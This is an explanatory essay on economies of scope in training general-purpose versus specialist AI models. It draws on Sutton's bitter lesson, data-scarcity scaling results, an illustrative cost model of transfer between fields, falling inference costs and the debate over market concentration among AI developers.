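# Economies of scope in training general-purpose AI models, and whether specialist models can survive

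## What economies of scope are, and how AI models come to have them

Economies of scope exist when it costs less to produce several things together than to produce each separately. Economists developed the idea for firms with more than one product, such as banks that take deposits and make loans. It also applies to AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These are generalist models, which companies train on many fields and sell for use in all of them, including writing, programming, legal research and medical advice. A specialist model is one whose developer deliberately concentrated its training on a single field.

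A firm that wants the best possible model for medicine can spend its whole budget on medical text and tasks, or it can train on everything, medicine included. It might choose broad training in the hope that arithmetic, statistics and careful reading learned from other material will help with diagnosis, and that sales to lawyers and programmers will help cover the cost. The Jerusalem Post, in *A surprise in the AI world*, reported a study in *Nature Medicine* in which general models, including Claude and Gemini, did better than dedicated medical tools. That result alone does not settle which kind of training is better, because a dedicated medical tool may be a general model with a medical library attached, rather than a model trained mainly on medicine.

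### The definition

The economists John Panzar and Robert Willig coined the term in the 1970s and set out the idea in a short article, *Economies of scope* (1981). Write C(a, b) for the lowest cost of producing an amount a of one product and b of another. There are economies of scope when

C(a, b) < C(a, 0) + C(0, b)

and the degree of scope is the saving as a share of the joint cost:

S = [C(a, 0) + C(0, b) − C(a, b)] / C(a, b)

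If a good medical model costs 100, a good legal model costs 100, and one model equally good at both costs 150, then S = (100 + 100 − 150) / 150 = 0.33, so making two separate models would cost a third more. At S = 0 the two options cost the same, and a negative S means that separate production is cheaper. For AI models, a and b have to stand for levels of performance, because a cheaper model that does both jobs badly is no substitute for two good specialists.

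A firm has economies of scale, as distinct from economies of scope, when its cost per unit falls as it makes more of the same product. Using an existing model to answer another million medical questions increases scale, while adding law to the model increases scope. In *Estimating Economies of Scale and Scope with Flexible Technology*, Triebs, Saal and colleagues give the standard measure of economies of scale for a firm with several products as total cost divided by the sum of each output times its marginal cost. If the result is above 1, increasing all outputs by the same proportion lowers the average cost.

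A firm can have economies of scope without economies of scale. Mintz's *A Note on Multiproduct Economies of Scale and Economies of Scope* gives an example with three products that cost 1 each when made alone. With one choice of numbers from the range Mintz considers, making all three together costs 2.6 instead of 3. But the scale measure is 2.6 / 2.8, or about 0.93, so increasing output of all three by 1% would raise costs by slightly more than 1%.

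Mintz also distinguishes the saving a firm gets by making all its products together from the "incremental" saving it gets by adding one more product to a group it already makes jointly. A firm may find it cheapest to make some products together and others separately. Similarly, it might be cheapest to train one model for mathematics and programming and another for protein design, rather than one model for everything or one for each field.

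*Scope Economies* (Pulley and Humphrey, 1991), a study of large American banks, divides the saving from joint production into two parts. The first comes from sharing fixed costs, since a branch network or a computer system costs much the same whether it serves one product or five. The second comes from complementarity, where work on one product makes another cheaper, as when a bank's records of a customer's deposits help it judge a loan. In the example above, suppose each model made alone needs 40 of overhead and 60 of work on its own field. Making the two together takes 40 of overhead and 120 of field work, less 10 because training in each field helps the other, for a total of 150. Of the 50 saved, 40 comes from sharing overhead and 10 from complementarity.

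The overhead part grows quickly with the number of products, because a firm that makes ten products jointly pays the overhead once instead of ten times. As Pulley and Humphrey note of their formula, this assumes that each specialised producer would need the same overhead as the joint one. That is a large assumption for AI, since a model that only reads chest X-rays may need only a small fraction of a generalist's training. Triebs and colleagues used data on publicly owned American electric utilities to test a related assumption, that specialised and integrated firms use the same technology. They rejected it, and dropping it changed their estimates of scope economies. An AI specialist can differ from a generalist in its whole design, so nobody can estimate its cost by taking the generalist's costs and setting the other fields to zero.

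The gains from economies of scope look modest in ordinary manufacturing. *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs* (Koh and Raval, 2025) uses American data from the 1970s that record which equipment and management expenses a firm's product lines shared. It estimates that halving these shared inputs would cut revenue by 3.4% for the average firm and by 4.0% for firms with ten or more lines. A generalist AI model is an extreme case by comparison, because almost the entire product is a shared input. For example, the same model answers questions from both lawyers and doctors.

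### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Pretraining sets most of them. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. Training thus lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that came next. The procedure is the same whether the text is about medicine, law or anything else. The model gets better at medical text because some of the training text is medical, and perhaps also because the rest of it helps.

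A developer can make a specialist at this point by pretraining from scratch on one field's data. This is the purest kind of specialist and the most expensive, because the model must learn even ordinary English from the field's own texts.

In continued pretraining, a developer takes a finished model and resumes next-word training, mostly on text from one field, such as medical journals or court decisions. The resulting model keeps most of the original model's abilities, though heavy training on one field can weaken its abilities in others. Developers often mix in general text to limit this loss.

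Developers then fine-tune most models on example questions with good answers, and afterwards train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. The grader may be a program that runs the model's code, a program that compares the final answer with a known one, a person, or another model. Training then makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. A specialist developer can use tasks from only one field at this stage. Some fields suit reinforcement learning much better than others, because a computer can check a proof or a program far more easily than a treatment plan.

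In distillation, a developer trains one model (the "student", typically small) to reproduce the outputs of another (the "teacher", typically large). If the developer collects a general-purpose teacher's answers only on medical questions, the student becomes a small medical specialist that learned its medical skill from a generalist.

All of these specialists except the one pretrained from scratch build on general training, so their developers need access to a strong general model, either their own or an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. According to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), adapting a generalist to one field is fairly easy, while extending a specialist to general use is considerably harder. A specialist can also fall behind as its base model becomes outdated. The law firm CMS, summarising a *Financial Times* article in *Small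 but mighty* (2026), notes that larger general models have often quickly overtaken models fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance, but that models fine-tuned for an individual firm may keep their advantage longer.

A specialist model's success is therefore not, by itself, evidence against economies of scope. If a model beats its base model after continued pretraining on medical journals, the medical training was worth adding, but the developer may still have needed the general training that came first.

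### Where the savings come from

Economies of scope in AI models have three sources: many uses share the cost of training one model, skills learned in one field carry over to others, and data and revenue from many uses help developers build the next model. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between these sources, although a developer could have any one of them without the others.

The most obvious source of economies of scope is the cost of pretraining, which a developer pays once and spreads across many groups of customers. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide a developer's costs into a large fixed cost for pretraining, a smaller fixed cost for each area of application, and a low cost for each use. They quote an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and expect economies of scope to be "very large"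 because one model can correct prose, plan holidays, check code and give health advice. They wrote when adapting a model cost little compared with pretraining it. Developers have since shifted much more of their computing to reinforcement learning, and the cost of any such training that serves only one field can't be spread across customers in other fields.

Transfer is the effect of training in one field on performance in another. It is positive if practice at programming makes a model better at diagnosis, and negative if it makes the model worse, perhaps because the two fields compete for the same parameters. Negative transfer is easy to confuse with opportunity cost. A developer with a fixed budget who adds legal text must drop some medical text, and the model may get worse at medicine simply because it was trained on less medical text. To isolate transfer, an experimenter has to hold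 the medical training constant and vary the rest.

Of the three sources, only transfer affects what a model can do. If no field helped any other, a generalist could still be the cheaper product, because all fields would share the research, the engineering and the failed trial runs, but it would be no better at medicine than a specialist with the same medical training. The saving would also be smaller than it first appears, because training on law would not reduce the computing needed for medicine. Learning ordinary language, which every field needs, can be counted either as a shared cost or as transfer from general text to medicine, but not as both, since that would count the saving twice.

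Feedback from use works over time, so it does not appear in C(a, b). People who use a model leave data that can improve its successor, and they pay for the successor's training. The data seem to matter less than the revenue. Korinek and Vipra judge that user data are not the main source of improvement, and they cite theoretical work in which feedback from data can even favour the firm that is behind, if each further batch adds little enough. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took in $16.286 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The spending figure covers both training new models and running existing ones. Anthropic plans to spend far more, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on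 compute*. A company that sold only to hospitals would struggle to finance anything similar.

But a firm can spend its revenue on several specialist models. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), an earlier version of Korinek and Vipra's paper, defined economies of scope at the company level, as one company producing several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies could. It found only "some" economies of this kind. A company could save money by sharing chips and staff across models and still sell a separate model for each field. The case for putting everything into one model rests on the shared cost and on transfer.

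### Rivalry between developers

How strongly training in one field improves a model in others affects how AI companies compete, and so how concentrated the market becomes. If transfer is strong, money spent on making a model better at programming also makes it better at medicine. The company with the best model then tends to lead in nearly every field, and customers can compare rivals directly on one scale. If transfer is weak, one company can lead in law and another in biology, and a law firm has little reason to switch when the biology model improves. These companies compete less directly, and each can charge more in its own field. In late 2024, the leading models seemed to compete on one scale. Korinek and Vipra called them close substitutes, because on a leaderboard built from users' votes the top model had only a 55.3% chance of beating the runner-up on a given request. More recently,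 the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* found that the number of developers offering the best quality available at some price had risen from two to eight in three years, and that a place in this group lasts only a few months. Both measures, however, score every model on a single scale. A company strong in law and weak in code could have the same average as one with the opposite strengths, so the two would look like substitutes even though customers would not treat them that way.

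### Five kinds of evidence

Training experiments come closest to measuring transfer itself. Researchers train otherwise identical models with and without data from other fields and test whether the added data improves or worsens performance in the field of interest. Because these experiments are expensive, most use models much smaller than the leading ones, and further argument is needed to apply the results to larger models.

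Matched comparisons test a specialist model against the base model it was built from. They show only whether extra training in one field improved that particular model, not how much the general training contributed to its performance.

A head-to-head test between a specialist model and the best generalists on the market is useful to a hospital choosing what to buy, but it is hard to tell from the result why one model won. A generalist may win because breadth helps, because its developer spent a hundred times as much, or because it is a year newer.

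Statistical analysis of many models' scores on many tests can show whether the models differ mainly in overall ability or also in their relative strengths. If models that are strong in law are nearly always strong in mathematics too, a single ranking describes the market well. Transfer could explain this pattern, but so could developers buying similar data and copying each other's methods.

Whether developers keep their specialist models, fold them into general ones or stop selling them is also evidence. Developers know their own costs, which outsiders do not, so their choices indicate what they found worth paying for. Triebs and colleagues urge caution about this kind of inference in other industries. Regulation and public ownership, as well as economies of scope, can leave an industry without specialised firms, and an industry made up entirely of specialists may be that way for historical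 reasons. Similarly, an AI company may drop a good specialist model because it has too few engineers to maintain two models.

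## The bitter lesson and what it says about specialist models

People who expect generalist models to win often appeal to "the bitter lesson". The phrase comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Richard Sutton, who invented several of the main techniques of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation end up the most effective, "and by a large margin". The essay is about how to build AI systems and does not discuss whether one system should cover many fields, so applying it to that question takes several further assumptions.

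### What Sutton argued

The cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but most research projects are too short to benefit. With a fixed amount of computing power, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what experts know. This helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. In the long run, Sutton argues, the gains level off and the added complexity makes it harder to use more computation. Other researchers then get better results with a simpler method that uses far more computation. Sutton names two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit: search, in which a program tries out many possibilities, and learning.

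The essay rests on four cases. The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges and standard shapes. Neural networks replaced them and kept only a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same filter to every part of an image.

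Sutton does not treat the bitter lesson as a law. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, he called it an observation about one period that need not hold for the next 70 years.

### General methods can produce specialist models

The winning systems in Sutton's four cases were all specialists. The program that beat Kasparov, for example, only played chess. MuZero, a more recent game-playing system from Google DeepMind, was specialised too. DeepMind used one method for many games but trained a separate model for each, as Patel pointed out in the interview, crediting the philosopher Toby Ord. Sutton replied that the idea was totally general, and that DeepMind had not set out to make one agent that played everything.

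So there are two claims here, and people often run them together:

- General methods that use more computation beat hand-built human knowledge.
- One model trained on everything beats a model trained on one field.

Sutton argues only for the claim about methods. A company that trains a neural network to predict the next word in court decisions, and on nothing else, is using a general method on narrow data. It writes no legal rules into the program, and it can use more computation until it runs out of court decisions. Bloomberg, the financial data company, did something similar when it trained BloombergGPT on a mixture of financial and general text. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept the bitter lesson and still argue for specialists. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build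 a system that predicts how proteins fold, but think such a system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

The lesson does count against specialists whose advantage comes from hand-designed structure, such as a network built around the geometry of molecules, but even there the matter is unsettled. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs and protein structures, and found no evidence that language models can generally replace specialised designs. Researchers working on proteins, chemistry and tables had each tried language-based representations, found them insufficient, and added specialised structure back. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) reports that specialised designs help small models to train, but leaves open whether scaling eventually removes the benefit. Rezaee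 proposes a controlled experiment to measure the remaining gap. Until someone runs it, Sutton's pattern is only a reasonable guess about these fields.

The conclusion that generalists win requires premises beyond Sutton's claim. A generalist could be better at medicine if medical data runs out before computation does and other fields share enough structure with medicine to make up the shortfall. Both conditions are needed, because a medical developer with unlimited medical data would normally do best to spend the whole budget on it, and other fields could not make up for a shortage if what a model learned from them did not transfer to medicine. Even without these conditions, a generalist could win because broad models attract more investment.

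### Whether the data in one field runs out

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) samples DCLM-Pool, a collection of web text with 240 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). No single profession has written anything close to that much. A specialist developer with more computing power than text has to train on the same text repeatedly, and at some point the model starts memorising it instead of learning from it.

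Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, measured how soon this happens. Earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues had found that, for a model trained on a single body of text, up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, and that the benefit ends at about 40. Sedova and colleagues, most of them at Apple, carried out more than 2,000 training runs in which they mixed a scarce body of text, such as German or mathematical web pages, with abundant general text. They adopt this formula for what the scarce text is worth:

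D_T = D × [1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

Here D is the number of distinct tokens, r is the number of passes, and r₁ is a constant estimated from the experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that a field has 10 billion tokens and r₁ is 10. Four passes are then worth about 36 billion tokens of new text, and 20 passes are worth about 95 billion. No number of passes is worth more than 110 billion, while leading models train on trillions of tokens.

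Mixing in general text raised the best number of passes over the scarce text to 15 to 20, because a steady supply of new text kept the model from memorising. A developer who cares only about the scarce subject should therefore still train mostly on general text. For a model with 539 million parameters and 50 million tokens of German, the best mixture for predicting German was only 1.9% German. But these models are very small, and the best number of passes fell as the models grew. It may fall further for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, since *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that they overfit more to repeated data.

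This is good evidence that a specialist needs general text, but it does not show that the developer should ignore the specialty. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, compared models that trained on specialist material during both general pretraining and fine-tuning with models that trained on it only in fine-tuning. The material was 300 million tokens of chemistry, music notation or mathematical proofs, repeated throughout pretraining. For proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model that saw the material in both stages beat a 3-billion-parameter model that had seen only general text in pretraining. Adding the material to pretraining closed 81% of the gap between the small and large models for music, and 23% for chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text.

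In some fields, developers can also generate their own data. A Go program can play against itself indefinitely, and a developer can generate mathematical or programming tasks and have a computer check the answers. Sutton's two games, chess and Go, are both fields of this kind, so they are weak evidence about medicine or law, where each new example may have to come from a real patient or lawsuit.

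An experimenter could test the premise by training two models with increasing amounts of computation, one on a single field and the other on the same field plus general text. If only the second keeps improving, the field's data has run out. The specialist's training should include the options a real developer would have, such as paying experts to write new material. Even a clear result would count mainly against specialists pretrained from scratch, because other specialists build on general training.

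### Whether fields share structure

In theory, breadth need not make a model better within a field. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that an ideal generalist, which predicts text as well as possible across all its tasks, matches every specialist on the specialist's own task and beats it only on other tasks. So if a real generalist is better at medicine than a medical model, the medical model must have fallen short of the ideal for lack of data, parameters or computing power. Skills learned in other fields can make up for some of that shortfall.

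*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) claims to show this in a scientific model with about a trillion parameters. It compares the model with Biology-Instruction, a specialist trained on the same underlying biological data. On a test of predicting protein fluorescence, the generalist scored 78.14 and the specialist 2.57. The paper credits both the generalist's larger size and its stronger general reasoning, but the comparison cannot separate the two. The generalist also trained on a version of the data rewritten in more fluent language. Showing that shared structure was responsible would require training a model of the same size on the same biological data without the other fields.

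Sutton himself told Patel that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere", and argued that when today's networks generalise well, it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. Patel replied that language models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving olympiad problems. Sutton answered that these successes are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the models saw in training. He may be too pessimistic about transfer, and controlled experiments can settle that better than an interview. But it is odd to cite him for the view that training on everything makes a model better at each task.

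### Whether broad models attract more money

The simplest reason to expect generalists to win may be that they receive more investment. An economist writing for Econlib in 2026 observed that people can see how well a method scales only once somebody pays for the computing power. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, expects the company that spends the most on training its medical AI to win.

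Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. According to *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, results of this kind are one big reason why Emergent Ventures, a grant programme, quickly rejects a fairly large number of proposals. If enough funders reason this way, specialists will have less money and do worse, whether or not breadth has any technical advantage.

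One could test how much money matters by comparing generalists and specialists that cost similar amounts to develop, including the cost of any base model. If specialists win these comparisons but lose in the market, investment explains the difference. The generalists on the market would still be better, and customers would be right to buy them, but a rich company could overtake them in medicine by concentrating on it.

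### Human knowledge in the training data

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an essay published by ICLR Blogposts, the linguist and AI researcher Anna Rogers (2026) questions whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson. Rogers distinguishes a "soft" reading, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many language researchers seriously hold the hard reading, since large models still have major faults that nobody knows how to fix.

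Rogers's main point is that the soft reading has a loophole. Sutton warned researchers against building their own knowledge into programs, but a language model gets its knowledge from text that people wrote. More computation made developers more dependent on such text. They now also select it carefully, sometimes to do well on particular benchmarks, which Rogers compares to the old practice of writing patterns by hand. She thinks text generated by other models doesn't remove the dependence, because it can teach a model the form of a good summary but can't supply new facts. Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel that language models are "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

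If Rogers is right, a hospital network with unpublished case records, or a law firm with decades of private contracts, owns data that a rival cannot replace with more chips. That favours specialists only if the owner keeps the data to itself. Generalist developers can license it or pay experts to produce something similar, and to some extent they already do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of companies that create training tasks for the large AI developers, to teach skills such as building financial models in Excel. A generalist trained this way gets some of its financial ability from deliberate training in finance, much as a specialist does.

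### Limited capacity

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists should outperform general models because every model has limited parameters and a limited training budget. A model that must also learn law has less of both left for proteins, and learning law may also make it worse at proteins, an effect called negative transfer. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every possible problem.

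The theorem has little bearing here because it covers all conceivable problems, most of which are meaningless noise, while medicine, law and programming have language and logic in common. The paper accepts that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. Its point about capacity is better, but developers can respond by building a larger model. Sedova and colleagues found that larger models always achieved lower error on the scarce text before they began to memorise it. Size helps specialists too, but a generalist developer with more customers can usually afford a larger model.

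Capacity matters most when the model has to be cheap to run. DatologyAI's specialised 1-billion-parameter model costs more to create than a fine-tuned version of an existing 3-billion-parameter model, but less to run. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* puts the break-even point at about 1 trillion tokens of use. A company that processes enormous numbers of similar documents could reach that volume. The saving is a good reason to buy a small specialist, but it does not mean the specialist would beat the best generalist on a hard case.

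### How people use the lesson today

Some recent uses of the phrase "the bitter lesson" keep to Sutton's meaning. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning and reports results for two sizes. The version with 104 billion parameters needed a hand-designed reward to learn to structure its answers and check its own work. The version with a trillion parameters learned both without that reward, so scale made a human-designed aid unnecessary, as it had in chess.

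Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that his 2017 "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" is "basically the same" as Sutton's. But Amodei's list of what matters includes training data with a broad distribution, which Sutton's essay never mentions. Amodei may well be right about breadth, but it is a separate claim, and it is the one that matters for the choice between generalists and specialists.

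In medicine, commentators often reach the same conclusion without citing Sutton. The Marginal Revolution post called it unsurprising that general models beat dedicated clinical tools in the *Nature Medicine* study. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that general models often outperform smaller bespoke ones once they are large and complex enough to take in data from specialist fields.

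The bitter lesson cannot explain this result, because neither side relied on hand-written medical rules. OpenEvidence, one of the clinical tools in the study, is itself a large language model trained on medical literature. Ghassemi's explanation depends on size and access to specialist data, and a specialist could in principle have both. If the general models won because their developers spent more, a medical company with a similar budget could catch up, but if training on other fields made them better at medicine, the company would have to train on those fields too.

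## The economics of training one model for many fields

How much a generalist saves depends largely on how much training in one field helps in others. If it helps a lot, a medical specialist has to spend nearly as much as a company that serves every profession. If it helps little, the specialist can match that company in medicine for a small fraction of the cost.

### A simple cost model

The cost model that follows is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of any real developer's costs. Suppose a generalist's developer has a training budget B and spends it evenly on n fields, so that each field receives B/n. The transfer rate, t, is the share of a unit of training in one field that counts as training in another. At t = 0.1, ten hours of computing spent on law improve the model's medicine as much as one hour spent on medicine. The generalist's effective training in medicine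 is what the developer spent on medicine plus a share t of what it spent on the other n − 1 fields:

E = B/n + t × (n − 1) × B/n = B[1 + t(n − 1)]/n

A specialist's developer spends everything on medicine, so E is also the budget it needs to match the generalist there. Twenty such specialists, one for each of 20 fields, would together cost 20 × E, while the generalist costs B. The degree of scope therefore comes to

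S = (nE − B)/B = t(n − 1)

With 20 fields, the numbers are:

| Transfer rate t | Budget a specialist needs, as a share of B | Degree of scope S |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 3.1% | −0.38 |
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 9.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 19 |

Economies of scope can be very large while a single specialist model remains affordable. At t = 0.1, training 20 separate models costs 2.9 times as much as training one generalist, yet a company that wants only the medical model can train it for 14.5% of B, the generalist's training cost. But the company must earn that back from hospitals alone, while the generalist's developer spent only 5% of B on medicine.

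Adding more fields doesn't much reduce the share of the generalist's budget that a specialist needs. Rearranging the formula gives this share as E/B = t + (1 − t)/n, which is only slightly more than t when there are many fields. At t = 0.1, going from 20 fields to 100 lowers the share from 14.5% to 10.9%, and it can't fall below 10% however many fields are added.

Even a slightly negative t does a lot of damage, because the harm from 19 other fields adds up. At t = −0.02, the generalist loses 38% of the value of its medical training, and at about −0.05 it loses all of it. Companies sell generalists that work in many fields, so the average transfer rate can't be much below zero, although particular pairs of fields may interfere with each other.

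For any t below 1, a specialist trained with the whole budget B beats the generalist in the specialist's field. At t = 0.1, it gets 6.9 times as much effective training there. In this cost model, training one model for many fields saves money, but it never makes the model better at medicine than spending the same money on medicine alone. The exception is a field whose own data has run out, as German text did in Sedova and colleagues' experiments.

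### Starting from an open-weight base

Few specialist models are trained from scratch. Cursor, which sells a code editor, built a programming model on an open-weight base. If a developer starts with an open-weight model that already has 80% of the generalist's effective training in the field, it has to supply only the other 20%. At t = 0.5, this reduces what the developer must supply from 52.5% of B to 10.5%, and at t = 0.1, from 14.5% to 2.9%.

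The 80% figure is too high if open models are far behind. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Korinek and Vipra estimate that the computing used in frontier models grows 4.1-fold a year in the long run. On that trend, a base one year behind would have about 24% of the frontier's training, and the specialist would need about 40% of B at t = 0.5. Larger open models should be closer to the frontier, though the gap varies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between open and closed models briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025.

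An open base model helps a specialist most when it replaces training that transfers well. Suppose pretraining has a transfer rate of 0.9 and reinforcement learning a rate of 0.1, and a generalist's developer spends 20% of its budget on pretraining and 80% on reinforcement learning. A specialist starting from scratch needs 29.7% of B, including 18.1 points for pretraining. If an open model supplies the pretraining, the specialist needs only 11.6%. These rates are invented too, though experimenters have tried to measure transfer in both stages. If they are roughly right, the shift of spending towards reinforcement learning helps specialists.

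### What the cost model leaves out

The formula measures effective training, but customers pay for performance, which improves more slowly than training grows. If a model's error rate were inversely proportional to the tenth root of its effective training, a specialist with half the generalist's effective training would make only about 7% more errors. For the same reason, the specialist above with 6.9 times the generalist's effective training would make only about 18% fewer errors, which may or may not be enough for a hospital to buy a separate product.

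Spending and transfer also vary by field. Developers spend far more on programming than on veterinary medicine, and transfer between programming and mathematics is probably stronger than between programming and poetry. If a developer spends a share w of its budget B on a field, and a fraction t of its other spending transfers to that field, its effective training there is B[w + t(1 − w)]. At t = 0.1, a field that gets 1% of the budget receives effective training worth 10.9% of B, and a field that gets 30% receives 37%. So a specialist can compete more easily in a field that the large developers neglect than in programming, where it would have to outspend them on their main business.

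The formula also omits overhead. If every developer must spend a fixed 10% of B before any training counts, S is still 1.7 even with no transfer, and the specialist needs 15% of B instead of 5%. A high measured S is therefore weak evidence of transfer.

Private data favors specialist models. An hour of training on a manufacturer's production records (Korinek and Vipra's example) may be worth many hours on any data a generalist's developer can obtain, but the cost model treats an hour on either as equally valuable.

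### The cost of running a model

How long a small specialist stays cheaper to run than a generalist depends on how fast generalists get cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 (the start date is from the full report, Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). They compared the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a PhD-level science test for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

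If the cost of running a generalist of a given quality falls 13-fold a year, a specialist of the same quality that costs a tenth as much to run loses its advantage in about 11 months (log 10 / log 13 = 0.90 years), unless its developer also cuts its running cost. DatologyAI's specialised proof model is a third of the size of the general model it beat. If running cost is proportional to size, the proof model would lose its advantage in about five months.

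The rate at which AI costs fall varies widely. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when a model has just reached it for the first time, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A tenfold cost advantage would last about six months at the faster rate and 18 months at the slower one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. At the lower rate, the advantage would last almost two years. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Some of the decline may come from developers selling below cost, which Korinek and Vipra noted signs of in 2024.

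The 11-month estimate holds only if the specialist never improves, but better chips and training methods lower its costs too. If both models' costs fall 13-fold a year, the specialist stays ten times cheaper indefinitely. If the specialist's costs fall 7-fold a year and the generalist's fall 13-fold, the advantage lasts almost four years. To keep up, however, the specialist's developer has to retrain it on each new base model and pay the cost of doing so, perhaps 10.5% of B, each time.

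Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten the leading developers less than people suppose, partly because those developers keep lowering the price of any given level of performance themselves. The same argument applies to specialists built on open models, if a low price is all they offer. Epoch AI, however, concludes that because others catch up so soon, a company will struggle to keep a market advantage if its models stop improving. It has to keep building better models or do better at something else, such as integrating its product into customers' software.

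### Whether the market will concentrate

Korinek and Vipra compare AI developers with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, until a shake-out left one or a few with large profits. Economies of scale and scope, network effects (a service becomes more useful as others join), data from users, and customers' reluctance to switch produced that outcome. Economies of scale and scope are as large for AI models as they were for platforms, and customers are also reluctant to switch. In addition, a market of a given size can support fewer developers as the cost of building a leading model rises.

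Korinek and Vipra identify a force toward monopoly that platforms did not have. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so the company with the best internal model may build the next one faster and widen its lead with each new model. They expect this to produce a monopoly only if further progress does not become harder too quickly.

The argument has several limits, most of which Korinek and Vipra point out themselves. Network effects are weak, because one person's use of ChatGPT does little to make it more useful to others. The market is growing along with training costs, and nobody knows which will grow faster. Entry was also easier than the theory suggests. Their first draft, from September 2023, described OpenAI as having a significant technological lead. A little over a year later, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4. xAI, founded in March 2023, had taken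 third place on the leaderboard within 17 months.

Stanford HAI reports that the leading developers were even closer by March 2026, with Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of each other in ratings based on users' votes. By Korinek and Vipra's formula, the first of the four had about a 53% chance of beating the fourth on a given request, compared with 58% in November 2024. Stanford HAI expects competition to shift towards cost, reliability and performance in particular domains.

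Economies of scope give each company a reason to cover many fields, but they don't by themselves reduce the number of companies. Half a dozen generalists can coexist if customers pay enough. Suppose customers in all 20 fields together spend 6B beyond running costs, enough to train six equal generalists. Each field is then worth 0.3B. At t = 0.1, a specialist starting from scratch needs a little under half of its field's revenue to break even. At t = 0.5, it would need more than all of that revenue, but only about a third if it starts from the 80% base.

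Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, see little sign that competition will force many developers out of the market. They argue that user data helps AI models less than it helped search engines, and that a newcomer can undercut an established developer because the product isn't free. They also surveyed 323 people about AI in their organisations. Among those who answered the question about models, 80% said their organisation used more than one and 38% said four or more. The survey's response rate was 0.5%, and three of the four authors have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases. Even if the result is accurate, it is hard to interpret, because a company that uses four models may have picked the best one for each kind of work or may be comparing similar products before choosing one.

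Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj are more pessimistic in *Old Moats for New Models*. They expect concentration because a few companies control what a developer needs besides the model itself, including computing capacity, non-public data and the means to serve millions of users. Newcomers would be limited to building fine-tuned applications on those companies' models. Much of this would appear in the cost model as overhead, which raises the specialist's costs at any transfer rate.

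They think the best hope of avoiding this is a "rogue" technology giant that gives its models away to weaken its rivals, and they named Meta as the candidate. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to do so because it earns its money from advertising and its early models were too weak to sell. A specialist that builds on an open-weight model therefore depends on another company's strategy, which can change.

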